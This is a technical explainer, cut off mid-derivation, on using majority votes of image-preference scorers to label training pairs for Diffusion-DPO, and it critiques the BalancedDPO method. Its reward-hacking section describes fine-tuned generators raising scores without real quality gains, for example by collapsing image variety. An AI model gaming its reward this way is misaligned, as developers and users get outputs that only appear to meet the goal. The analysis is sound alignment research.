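# Majority voting among image-preference scorers as a filter for their biases

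## What are image-preference scorers, and what goes wrong when only one is used?

Majority voting among image-preference scorers is a way to label data for fine-tuning text-to-image models. An image-preference scorer, or reward model, takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a number meant to predict human preference or one aspect of quality. Several scorers each vote for one of two images made for the same prompt, and the majority's choice becomes the training label. If one scorer makes an error that the others don't share, they should outvote it. In *BalancedDPO*, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make this claim for their training method of the same name, calling the majority a "consensus filter" against the "corner-case" biases of single scorers.

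A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open diffusion models. Training gradually adds random noise to real images and teaches a neural network to predict that noise so that the network can remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps, guided by the prompt at every step. Training teaches the model what captioned web images look like, which is not the same as what users want. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual failures: wrong object counts and colours, blur and artefacts, and sometimes violent or explicit content.

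Developers therefore add a second round of training on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two images for the same prompt, one labelled the winner and the other the loser. People can label the pairs, but they are slow. A scorer can label any pair immediately, including pairs that no person has looked at.

### Six scorers

The oldest scorer in common use is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with captions rather than to predict preferences. One encoder turns the image into a vector, a second does the same for the text, and the CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and CLIP's training used no human judgements of image quality.

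LAION-Aesthetics, from 2022, scores images without using the prompt. LAION, a non-profit that compiles open image datasets, trained a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder to predict people's ratings of single images. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), those ratings came from AVA, a collection of rated photographs, and Simulacra, a collection of rated generated images. The predictor also helped to clean Stable Diffusion's training data, so it had influenced the generators before anyone used it as a reward.

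Three scorers from 2023 learned from comparisons between images instead of ratings. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt, which produced 136,892 compared pairs on 8,878 prompts over two months. The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the resulting images. The scorer starts from BLIP, a vision-language network, and combines text and image features to compute a score.

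In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) made PickScore by fine-tuning a large version of CLIP on choices collected through a web app. Users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or called a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image and asked again. Unlike hired annotators, the people judging the images were the ones who wanted them. The version of the dataset used for PickScore holds 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

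HPSv2 also starts from CLIP, but its labels came from 57 contractors, who made 798,090 choices. Earlier datasets consisted mostly of Stable Diffusion output, so Wu and colleagues widened the range by using images from nine generators as well as ordinary photographs. They also had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts to remove style words.

Its successor, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), is much larger and replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Ma, Shui and colleagues report 1.17 million comparisons, but give the figure as 1.5 million pairs in their training details. The images include high-quality photographs and the output of 16 generators. Nine to nineteen annotators judged each pair, except for images from the commercial service Midjourney, where users' own selections served as labels. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image,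 to allow for pairs on which annotators disagree.

The six scales have little in common:

| Scorer | Input | Scale | Typical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | image and prompt | cosine similarity, −1 to 1 | averages of 0.20 to 0.28 for six generators (Xu and colleagues) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | image only | 1 to 10 | 4.1 to 4.6 on sample images (Tamboli and colleagues) |
| ImageReward | image and prompt | no fixed limits | averages of −1.24 to 0.54 for six generators (Xu and colleagues) |
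| PickScore | image and prompt | inner product of two vectors, times a learned constant | 0.17 to 0.21 on sample images, apparently without the constant (Tamboli and colleagues) |
| HPSv2 | image and prompt | inner product times 100 | averages of 23.1 to 28.2 for 20 generators (Wu and colleagues) |
| HPSv3 | image and prompt | no fixed limits | averages of −0.24 to 10.55 for 11 generators (Ma and colleagues) |

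A gap of 0.1 is large for CLIP and negligible for HPSv3.

Ma and colleagues counted how often each scorer gave the higher number to the image that people had preferred. On their own test set, HPSv3 was right on 76.9% of pairs, PickScore on 65.6%, HPSv2 on 65.3%, LAION-Aesthetics on 59.9%, ImageReward on 58.6% and CLIP on 48.6%, which is slightly worse than chance. The choice of test set favours HPSv3, whose lead over HPSv2 shrinks to about one point on ImageReward's test set (66.8% against 65.7%). Wu and colleagues put the agreement between two individuals at 65.3% on ImageReward's test set and 78.1% on their own, so a scorer with accuracy in the sixties may be close to what a single person would manage. On the HPSv2 test set, LAION-Aesthetics reached 76.8%, ahead of ImageReward's 74.0%, even though it never receives the prompt, so looks alone evidently explain much of which image people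 pick.

Researchers still use the scorers of 2021 to 2023, although newer ones are more accurate. BalancedDPO, published in a journal in April 2026, combines the votes of CLIP, LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and HPS. *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) fits personal reward models to the recorded choices of 631 users in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. Two papers are weak evidence of general practice, but they show that HPSv3 has not completely replaced the older scorers.

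### How a preference label changes the generator

Most of these scorers, and the training methods that use their labels, rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x^w$ for the winning image, $x^l$ for the losing one and $r(c,x)$ for the score of image $x$. The probability that a person prefers $x^w$ is then

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

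The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. To train a scorer, researchers adjust its weights until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that people made.

The older way to use a trained scorer was reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces images, the scorer grades them, and training adjusts the generator to raise its grades. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a 2025 textbook, the drawbacks are that each update needs fresh images, several large models must run at once, and the generator can exploit flaws in the scorer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, removes the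 reinforcement-learning stage.

DPO starts from the same goal. The generator, which produces image $x$ for prompt $c$ with probability $p_\theta(x\mid c)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, should earn a high average score without straying far from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the generator from before training:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

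Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and generated images, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions differ, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution $p^*$, which multiplies the reference probability of each image by $e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z(c)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the solution expresses the score through the generator:

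$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

$Z(c)$ is the same for both images of a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that contains no score at all:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right).$$

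The average now runs over the labelled pairs. Training lowers the loss by making the winner more probable, relative to the reference model, than the loser. The label affects the loss only by determining which image is marked $w$ and which is marked $l$. If a scorer swaps them, the same formula pushes the generator towards the worse image.

Diffusion models need one more step, because $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ is not something anyone can read off them. The same picture can arise along countless denoising paths, and its probability adds up all of them. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, compares whole paths from noise to image instead. As *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, the function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the path loss that training can estimate from one random step at a time. The probabilities of single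 steps then give way to ordinary noise-prediction errors. In the notation of *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), adapted slightly, the result is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, T\, \omega_t\,(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)\big),$$

$$\Delta^w = \big\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,c,t)\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t,c,t)\big\|^2.$$

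$T$ is the number of denoising steps, $t$ is a step drawn at random, and $\omega_t$ is the weight for that step. Mixing the noise $\epsilon^w$ into the winning image gives its noisy version $x^w_t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the trained and reference models' predictions of that noise. $\Delta^l$ is the same quantity as $\Delta^w$, but for the losing image. A negative $\Delta^w$ means that the trained model denoises the winner better than the reference does, and the loss falls when this improvement exceeds any improvement on the loser.

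### Reward hacking

A generator can raise its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, to maximise PickScore, then used the original and fine-tuned models to generate six pictures each of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, with the same random seeds. The original model's pictures vary in pose and background. The fine-tuned model's pictures earn high PickScores but have lost that variety. PickScore grades one image at a time, so it doesn't penalise a model for making the same picture repeatedly.

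That example used DRaFT, a fine-tuning method that sends the scorer's gradient back through the denoising steps. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), who introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, saw a similar collapse when they trained on LAION-Aesthetics, and took it as a sign of deficiencies in the scorer. Jena and colleagues disagree. They prove that if nothing restrains the generator, it maximizes its score under any scorer, even a perfect one, by putting all probability on the single highest-scoring image for each prompt.

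Both can be right about different parts of the problem, but voting can address only one part. Better labels can correct for a scorer that prefers the wrong images. Preventing a loss of variety under a good scorer requires limiting how far the generator moves, which DPO does through $\beta$ and the reference model. DPO is also less exposed than DRaFT because it only learns which of two existing images won and never follows the scorer's gradient. It is most vulnerable to systematic errors. Random mislabelling pushes the generator in no particular direction and partly cancels out, whereas a scorer that consistently favours the more saturated image steadily pushes the generator towards saturation.

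### The biases of single scorers

Tamboli and colleagues trained models on Pick-a-Pic images labelled by one scorer at a time, and report a fault with each. Training on the aesthetics score produces images with photographic polish, such as strong colour and blurred backgrounds, but loses details of the prompt. Images from models trained on CLIP or PickScore keep the content but look flat. HPS does better overall but carries over the styles of its training data.

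This account is based on a figure with four prompts: a boy playing chess, a blue rabbit in Pixar style, a person riding a shark and a pirate guinea pig. The passage gives no count of how often each fault occurs, so the account is best read as a set of hypotheses. The win rates in the same paper allow a rough check on some of them. A win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's image scores higher than another's. Here, the comparison is with the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

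Training on the aesthetics score did move the model's images away from the text, as one would expect, since that scorer doesn't see the prompt. The model won on only 26.9% of prompts when CLIP did the scoring.

There is some outside evidence of a style bias in HPS. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several scorers with 45 animal prompts and found that HPSv2 led to more colourful and less photographic images. Its training data may explain this. Roughly three quarters of the training prompts come from DiffusionDB, where 28.5% of the original prompts mention "artstation", a showcase site for digital art, and 15% name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Rewriting the prompts with ChatGPT removed many such words but kept the subjects that people had wanted in that style.

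The claim about CLIP and PickScore is the weakest. The CLIP-trained model beat the untuned one on the aesthetics score for 63.3% of prompts, though one would expect that score to fall if CLIP-only training made images flat. The model trained on the aesthetics score did so for only 57.6%. The CLIP-trained model's win rate on HPS was just 11.5%, so something was wrong with its images, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they were flat.

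PickScore is also hard to group with CLIP. The model tuned with PickScore gained a little on CLIP and lost a little on aesthetics, which loosely fits that grouping. But Kirstain and colleagues, who built PickScore, noticed that it often picks a prettier image than CLIP does, at times at the expense of the prompt. When Ma and colleagues used it to select images over several rounds, the results were oversaturated and did not match the prompt well. If PickScore does tend to favor looks over the prompt, it errs in the same direction as LAION-Aesthetics, and two of BalancedDPO's four votes may already be wrong on a pair where the prettier image ignores the prompt.

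## How does majority voting turn several scores into one training label?

BalancedDPO keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss but changes how each image pair is labelled. The original Diffusion-DPO code already lets users replace human choices with those of one scorer. Users can choose the aesthetics score, CLIP, PickScore or HPS, according to the instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. BalancedDPO uses all four scorers and gives each one vote.

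### The algorithm

Tamboli and colleagues take prompts and image pairs from Pick-a-Pic but don't use the choices that its users made. Call the two images of a pair $x^1$ and $x^2$. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of 128 pairs and goes through these steps:

1. Each scorer grades both images. Its vote is +1 if $x^1$ scores at least as high as $x^2$, and −1 otherwise.
2. The algorithm adds up the votes and keeps only the sign of the total.
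3. If the sign is positive, $x^1$ becomes the winner and $x^2$ the loser. If it is negative, they swap roles.
4. The generator gets one DPO update from the labelled batch.
5. After every 100 training steps, a copy of the current generator replaces the reference model.

In symbols, with $K$ scorers and $r_k$ for the score from scorer $k$,

$$s_k = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } r_k(c,x^1) \ge r_k(c,x^2)\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad s = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\Big).$$

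The loss is then

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma(\beta\, s\, l_\theta), \qquad l_\theta = \log\frac{p_\theta(x^1\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^1\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^2\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^2\mid c)}.$$

The quantity $l_\theta$, or $l$ for short, measures how far the generator has shifted towards $x^1$ and away from $x^2$, compared with the reference model. (The paper prints $p_\theta$ in the denominators as well, which is evidently a misprint because it would make $l$ always zero.) Swapping the images reverses the sign of $l$, so multiplying by $s$ has the same effect as putting the winner first in the ordinary DPO loss.

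Training processes 256,000 pairs over 2,000 steps. Pick-a-Pic has more than 500,000 pairs, so training uses most of them once or not at all. The algorithm computes the votes during training, but it could compute them beforehand because the images and the scorers never change. The scorers therefore never score images the generator makes during training.

Step 5 doesn't depend on voting, so a developer could also use it with a single scorer. Right after each refresh, the generator and the reference model are identical, so $l$ is zero for every pair. The DPO loss then restrains only the movement since the last refresh, so the generator can drift further from the original Stable Diffusion than a fixed reference model would allow. Tamboli and colleagues first present the refresh as a way to let the model move away from its starting point, but later describe it as "gradually tightening" the constraint.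 The first description fits the algorithm better.

The term "consensus filter" is loose, because a majority vote discards only tied pairs and labels the rest. It removes the outvoted scorers' influence on a pair's label but keeps the pair. If both images are poor, the pair still stays in the training set, with one image labeled as preferred. A unanimity rule does filter the data, since it drops every pair on which any scorer disagrees.

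### One pair on four scales

Suppose the prompt asks for a red bicycle leaning against a blue door. Image A shows exactly that, in dull light. Image B is a more attractive photograph, but the bicycle is green. The scores below are invented, but their sizes follow the statistics that Tamboli and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the standard deviation is 0.105 for the aesthetics score, 0.046 for CLIP, 0.013 for HPS and 0.0086 for PickScore.

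| Scorer | Image A | Image B | A minus B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.279 | 0.268 | +0.011 | A |
| CLIP | 0.391 | 0.360 | +0.031 | A |
| PickScore | 0.194 | 0.188 | +0.006 | A |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 4.43 | 4.56 | −0.13 | B |
| Total | 5.294 | 5.376 | −0.082 | A, by 3 to 1 |

Adding the raw scores makes B the winner, even though three scorers prefer A. Aesthetics scores vary over a wider range, so an ordinary difference on that scale outweighs the other three together. The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Some researchers multiply HPS by 100, which would turn its gap of 0.011 into 1.1 and make A the winner. The vote depends only on which image each scorer rates higher, so any rescaling that preserves the order of a scorer's outputs leaves the label unchanged.

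Dividing each gap by the scorer's standard deviation also solves the problem of scale. A then leads by 0.85, 0.67 and 0.70 standard deviations on the first three scorers and trails by 1.24 on the fourth, aesthetics, so the normalized sum favours A, as the vote does. The two methods give different results if B's aesthetics score rises to 4.73. B then leads by 2.9 standard deviations on aesthetics, more than A's combined lead of 2.2 on the other scorers, so B wins the normalized sum but still loses the vote.

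The vote ignores the size of each lead, so a lead of 0.0001 on PickScore counts as much as a lead of 0.02. This helps if B's large lead on aesthetics arises because that scorer gives too much weight to saturated colour. But if B really is far better looking and A's three leads are mostly noise, the vote discards the most useful number in the table.

Tamboli and colleagues also say that converting scores to votes prevents reward hacking, because the generator can't exploit very high values from one noisy scorer. But this protection comes from DPO, which uses only the label, even when a single scorer provides it. Extreme values become a problem when a developer combines the scores before choosing the winner.

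### Ties

With four scorers, a vote can end in a tie. Six of the 16 possible vote combinations are 2–2 splits, so 37.5% of pairs would tie if the votes were independent and each scorer was equally likely to choose either image. Real scorers should agree more often than that. If each independently chose the better image 65% of the time, close to the accuracy of PickScore and HPSv2 on the HPSv3 test set, 31% of pairs would tie. At 80% accuracy, 15% would tie. Scorers with similar training data would probably tie less often, but a panel split between scorers that favour attractive images and scorers that favour images matching the prompt could tie more often. Tamboli and colleagues don't report the number of ties.

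The BalancedDPO paper is also inconsistent about how it treats tied pairs. By the usual definition, the sign of zero is zero. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$ whatever the generator does, so its gradient is zero and the pair has no effect on training. At a tie rate of 37.5%, about 48 of the 128 pairs in a batch would have no effect. BalancedDPO would then be filtering its data, but by removing evenly split pairs and keeping those where only one scorer disagrees.

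The text below the formula gives a different rule. It sets $s = 1$ when a majority prefers $x^1$ and $s = -1$ "otherwise", which counts every tie as a preference for the second image. If the dataset stores the images in random order, this adds random errors to the labels. If the order follows some pattern, the generator learns the pattern. That could happen with Pick-a-Pic, whose app kept the image the user had chosen and replaced the other. Because the paper supports both readings, anyone reproducing the method would need to check which rule the public code applies.

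Ties also weaken the basic argument for voting. On a panel of four, three scorers can outvote a fourth that has an individual bias (one they don't share) only if all three agree. If they split 2–1 in favour of the better image and the biased scorer joins the minority, the vote is tied. The pair then drops out of training or is labelled in favour of the second image, even though most of the unbiased scorers were right. In the bicycle example, PickScore voted for the image that matches the prompt. If it had voted for the prettier image, as its builders noticed it often does, A would have lost its majority.

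A fifth scorer would rule out ties. The biased scorer would then be outvoted whenever at least three of the other four chose the better image, but it would cast the deciding vote if they split evenly. A developer could instead treat a tie as information. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, argue that the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO handles frequent ties between language-model answers poorly because it allows only a win or a loss. They propose a version that adds ties as a third outcome.

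### Do disagreeing scorers cancel each other out?

Tamboli and colleagues present their method as an improvement on another way to combine scorers, in which each scorer has its own DPO loss and training minimizes the weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{sum}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{k} w_k \log\sigma(\beta\, s_k\, l_\theta).$$

The March 2025 version of the paper warned that the gradients of these losses might cancel or, if the weights were poorly chosen, diverge. The 2026 version adds an example in which two scorers with similar weights vote +1 and −1. The two gradients nearly cancel, so the generator learns almost nothing from the pair. Tamboli and colleagues argue that a majority vote resolves the disagreement and gives a clear direction.

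In this example, the two scorers' votes, +1 and −1, add up to zero, so the majority signal is zero and the generator gets no update. An update would require an extra rule to break the tie, and then the rule would set the direction, not the scorers.

There is also a mistake in the formula behind the example. Differentiating the loss for scorer $k$ gives a gradient of

$$-\beta\, s_k\,\sigma(-\beta\, s_k\, l)\,\nabla_\theta l,$$

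but the paper leaves out the $s_k$ inside $\sigma$. Without it, two opposite votes with equal weight cancel at every value of $l$. With it, they cancel only at $l = 0$, where the generator has moved towards neither image. Suppose that training on other pairs has already shifted the generator towards $x^1$, so that $\beta l = 1$. The vote for $x^1$ now pulls with a strength of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ and the vote for $x^2$ with $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, both in multiples of $\beta$. The net pull of 0.46 moves the generator back towards indifference. The summed loss thus teaches the generator to have no preference between the two images, while a majority signal of zero leaves in place whatever preference it has picked up elsewhere.

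When three of four scorers agree, the dissenting vote cancels one of the other three. At $l = 0$ each vote pulls with a strength of one half, so three votes against one leave a net pull of 1, or one quarter after dividing by the number of scorers. The majority label pulls with a strength of one half. The summed loss therefore pulls the generator in the same direction as the majority label, but half as hard. A developer who finds this too slow can raise the learning rate, though that would also speed up training on the unanimous pairs.

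This conflict is milder than the usual one in training for several goals at once, where the gradients point in different directions in weight space and sometimes no step improves every goal. Here, all the losses for a pair depend on the generator only through the number $l$, so their gradients lie along one line and differ only in sign and size. Harder conflicts can still arise between pairs, for instance when one pair's label favors a plain background and another's favors a busy one. Voting doesn't prevent those, because each pair still pushes the same weights in its own direction.

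DPO does not necessarily stall when its labels conflict. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes a language-model experiment on data that mixed the preferences of a majority and a minority, with no vote beforehand to settle disagreements. As training went on, the model favoured the majority's preferred answers more and more strongly, while its margins on the minority's pairs were negative and kept falling.

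Tamboli and colleagues don't test the summed loss directly. Their "vanilla" baseline adds the raw scores and takes the sign of the result, the method that went wrong on the bicycle pair. It produces one label per pair, so no gradients can cancel within the pair. Yet in the appendix they use the summed-loss formula to explain its poor results. The closest comparison is a baseline that picks one scorer at random at each training step and uses its label. On average, its gradient equals that of the equally weighted summed loss, divided by the number of scorers, but the random choice adds noise. BalancedDPO had higher win rates than this baseline against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all four scorers, but its advantage could come from majority labels, less noisy labels, or both.

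### What the generator learns from a split vote

The summed loss has a simple solution if the weights are equal. Let $m$ of the $K$ scorers vote for $x^1$, and write $z = \beta l$. The loss for the pair is

$$L(z) = -m\log\sigma(z) - (K-m)\log\sigma(-z).$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z) = 1-\sigma(z)$, so

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -m\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) + (K-m)\,\sigma(z) = K\sigma(z) - m.$$

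Setting this to zero gives

$$\sigma(\beta l) = \frac{m}{K}, \qquad \beta l = \ln\frac{m}{K-m}.$$

The generator's implied probability of preferring $x^1$ should equal that image's share of the vote. For a 3–1 split, the best value of $\beta l$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, which gives a preference of 75%. At that point, the dissenting vote balances the other three, and the pair stops moving the generator. A 2–2 split has its optimum at $l = 0$, and only a unanimous vote has no finite optimum. The result is approximate for a diffusion model because training estimates the loss from single denoising steps, and a network that shares its weights across all pairs can't match each target exactly.

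The majority label treats 3–1 and 4–0 alike. When $x^1$ wins, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta l)$, which keeps falling as $l$ grows and so always rewards a larger margin between winner and loser. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, describe this as a general weakness of DPO. It weakens the link to the reference model and helps explain why DPO often becomes unstable over several passes through the data. BalancedDPO's run is short enough that this may do little harm. Summing the scorers' losses would give a 3–1 pair a finite target, but BalancedDPO's refreshes of the reference model would undermine it. Each refresh resets $l$ to zero, so the summed loss would push $\beta l$ towards $\ln 3$ again, measured from the new reference model.

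Cho and colleagues replace the hard label with a target based on the number of votes. With $v_1$ votes for the first option and $v_2$ for the second, the target probability is

$$\frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c},$$

where the constant $c$ (unrelated to the prompt) controls how much evidence it takes to move the target away from 50%. The formula treats the votes as independent draws and gives the average estimate of the underlying preference, starting from a belief centred on 50%. With $c = 1$, a result of 101 to 9 gives a target of 91%, and 15 to 14 gives 52%. If $c$ is zero, the target is the same as for the summed loss. Any positive $c$ makes the target finite even for a unanimous vote.

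The next table applies the three rules to a panel of four scorers. The starting push is how strongly the loss pulls towards the winner at $l = 0$, in multiples of $\beta$. The summed loss is divided by four.

| Votes | Majority label | Summed losses | Vote-count target, $c = 1$ (Cho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | no finite target, starting push 1/2 | no finite target, starting push 1/2 | 83%, starting push 1/3 |
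| 3–1 | no finite target, starting push 1/2 | 75%, starting push 1/4 | 67%, starting push 1/6 |
| 2–2 | no update if $s = 0$ | 50%, no starting push | 50%, no starting push |

Because BalancedDPO trains on most pairs at most once, the initial gradient from each pair may matter more than the final target. Under both soft-label rules, that gradient is twice as large for a unanimous pair as for a 3–1 pair, while the majority rule weights the two equally.

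When three scorers outvote a fourth, whether the majority label or the summed loss works better depends on who is wrong. If the fourth scorer is wrong because of an individual bias, the majority label removes its influence on that pair, whereas under the summed loss its vote halves the correct training signal. If the three share a bias and the fourth is right, the majority label keeps their error at full strength and the summed loss halves it. The majority label therefore suits a panel whose errors are mostly individual, and the summed loss limits the damage when several scorers make the same mistake, though neither reverses a mistake by the majority.

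Cho and colleagues tested vote-count targets on language models, using online comments and their vote counts. With LLaMA 7B, plain DPO beat the model it started from in only 32.7% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm, a general set of instructions. Vote-count targets raised this to 55.4%. However, softening every label by the same amount, regardless of the votes, reached 52.1%, so most of the improvement came from softening the labels rather than from using the votes. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, plain DPO won 55.9% of comparisons, vote-count targets barely more at 57.1%, and uniform softening 49.6%, each with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

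The formula is also harder to justify for scorers than for people. A hundred voters may be a reasonable sample of the public, but the four scorers weren't chosen at random from a larger population. If PickScore and HPS nearly always agree, their two votes contain little more information than one, and a 3–1 split doesn't mean that 75% of people would prefer the winning image. The soft target measures how divided the panel is, and turning that into a probability of being right would require checking the panel against human choices.

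Both hard and soft labels reduce the votes to a single number per pair, which creates another problem. When A wins the bicycle pair, training pushes the generator away from everything that distinguishes B, including its better light. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, call this a reward conflict. The overall winner is worse on some quality, and DPO trains the generator in the wrong direction on it.

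MCDPO keeps the separate results. During training, the generator receives the prompt together with a win, loss or tie for each quality, such as a win on matching the text and a loss on aesthetics. Each pair also appears in reverse, with the outcomes flipped. The generator can thus learn what a win on each quality looks like, and a user can later ask for wins on all of them. Unlike BalancedDPO, MCDPO needs extra network components and a preliminary round of training to teach the generator to use the new input.

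### Weighted votes

Tamboli and colleagues mention that some scorers could have more influence than others. The label would then be

$$s = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k\Big),$$

where $w_k$ reflects confidence in scorer $k$ or the priority of what it measures. They don't test this version.

With only four scorers, many different weights produce the same labels. Suppose three scorers have a weight of 1 and the fourth has a weight of $w$. If $w$ is between 1 and 3, the fourth scorer decides every 2–2 split but loses when the other three oppose it, so weights of 1.1 and 2.9 produce the same labels. Above 3, the fourth scorer determines every label. The summed loss changes more gradually with $w$ because its target is the winning side's share of the total weight. For example, if the fourth scorer has a weight of 2 and one other scorer agrees with it, the target is 3/5.

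The simplest way to break ties would be to give one scorer's vote slightly more weight, but that scorer's biases would then determine the labels for the pairs on which the panel is most divided. Tamboli and colleagues object to weighted sums of scores partly because nobody knows the right weights, and the same objection applies here. It also applies to equal votes, which give CLIP as much influence as PickScore even though CLIP did slightly worse than chance on the HPSv3 test set.

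## When is a majority more accurate than the best scorer?

A majority is more accurate than the best scorer when the scorers are about equally good and rarely make the same mistakes. The classic form of this idea is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose $N$ voters choose between two options, with $N$ odd. For an image pair, the options are the two images, and the correct choice is the one that people prefer. The theorem assumes that exactly one option is correct and that either is equally likely to be. Every voter picks the correct one with the same probability $p$, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake says nothing about whether another is wrong. The majority is then right with probability

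$$P_N = \sum_{h=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{N-h}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $h$ voters are right. With three voters who are each right 65% of the time, all three are right on 27.46% of pairs and exactly two on 44.36%, so the majority is right on 71.8%. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states the theorem that $P_N$ rises towards 1 as voters are added if $p$ is above one half, and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below it.

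| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 37.9% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 65% | 71.8% | 76.5% | 82.8% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |

BalancedDPO has four scorers, but adding a fourth equally accurate scorer to three doesn't make the majority more accurate if a coin flip decides ties. The fourth vote matters only when the first three split 2–1 and it joins the minority, creating a tie. In these cases the original majority is as likely to be right as wrong (both have probability $3p^2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is each scorer's accuracy), so the coin flip doesn't change overall accuracy. If each scorer is right 65% of the time, accuracy stays at 71.8%. If ties are dropped instead, the majority is right on 81.7% of the remaining pairs.

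### One biased scorer on a panel of four

The theorem concerns accuracy over all pairs, while BalancedDPO's claim is about the pairs on which one scorer has a bias the others don't share. For example, one of four scorers might always be wrong when the worse image has stronger colours, while the other three are each right 65% of the time, independently.

On these pairs, the biased scorer is always wrong, so the other three must all be right to win the vote, which happens 27.5% of the time. Another 44.4% of pairs tie. If coin flips break the ties, the panel labels 49.6% of the pairs correctly. If the ties are dropped, 49.4% of the remaining labels are correct. The vote is much more accurate than the biased scorer but less accurate than any one of the other three.

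On a panel of four, raising the accuracy of the three unbiased scorers helps, but the majority stays less accurate than any one of them unless they are right 100% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, the panel reaches 70.4% with ties broken by coin flip. A panel of five does better because the majority is still right when one of its four unbiased scorers is wrong. On these pairs, it is more accurate than any one of them once each is right more than 76.8% of the time. If each is right 65% of the time, the majority is right only 56.3% of the time.

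Voting can still improve accuracy overall, because the biased scorer may be useful on other pairs. But to outvote a bias, the other scorers must be accurate as well as independent, and most of the scorers in use are right on about 60% to 70% of pairs in the harder tests.

### Scorers of unequal accuracy

When one voter is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it on pairs it would have labelled correctly. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, Kirstain and colleagues report 70.5% for PickScore, 60.8% for CLIP-H (the large version of CLIP from which they built PickScore) and 56.8% for the LAION-Aesthetics predictor. If the three erred independently, their majority would be right with probability

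$$ab + ac + bc - 2abc = 0.687,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three accuracies. PickScore alone does better, at 70.5%.

The best rule for independent voters follows from Bayes' theorem. As before, $s_k$ is scorer $k$'s vote, +1 for image $x^1$ and −1 for $x^2$. Let $p_k$ be the scorer's accuracy, whichever image is better. If both images start with even odds, the odds that $x^1$ is better after the votes are

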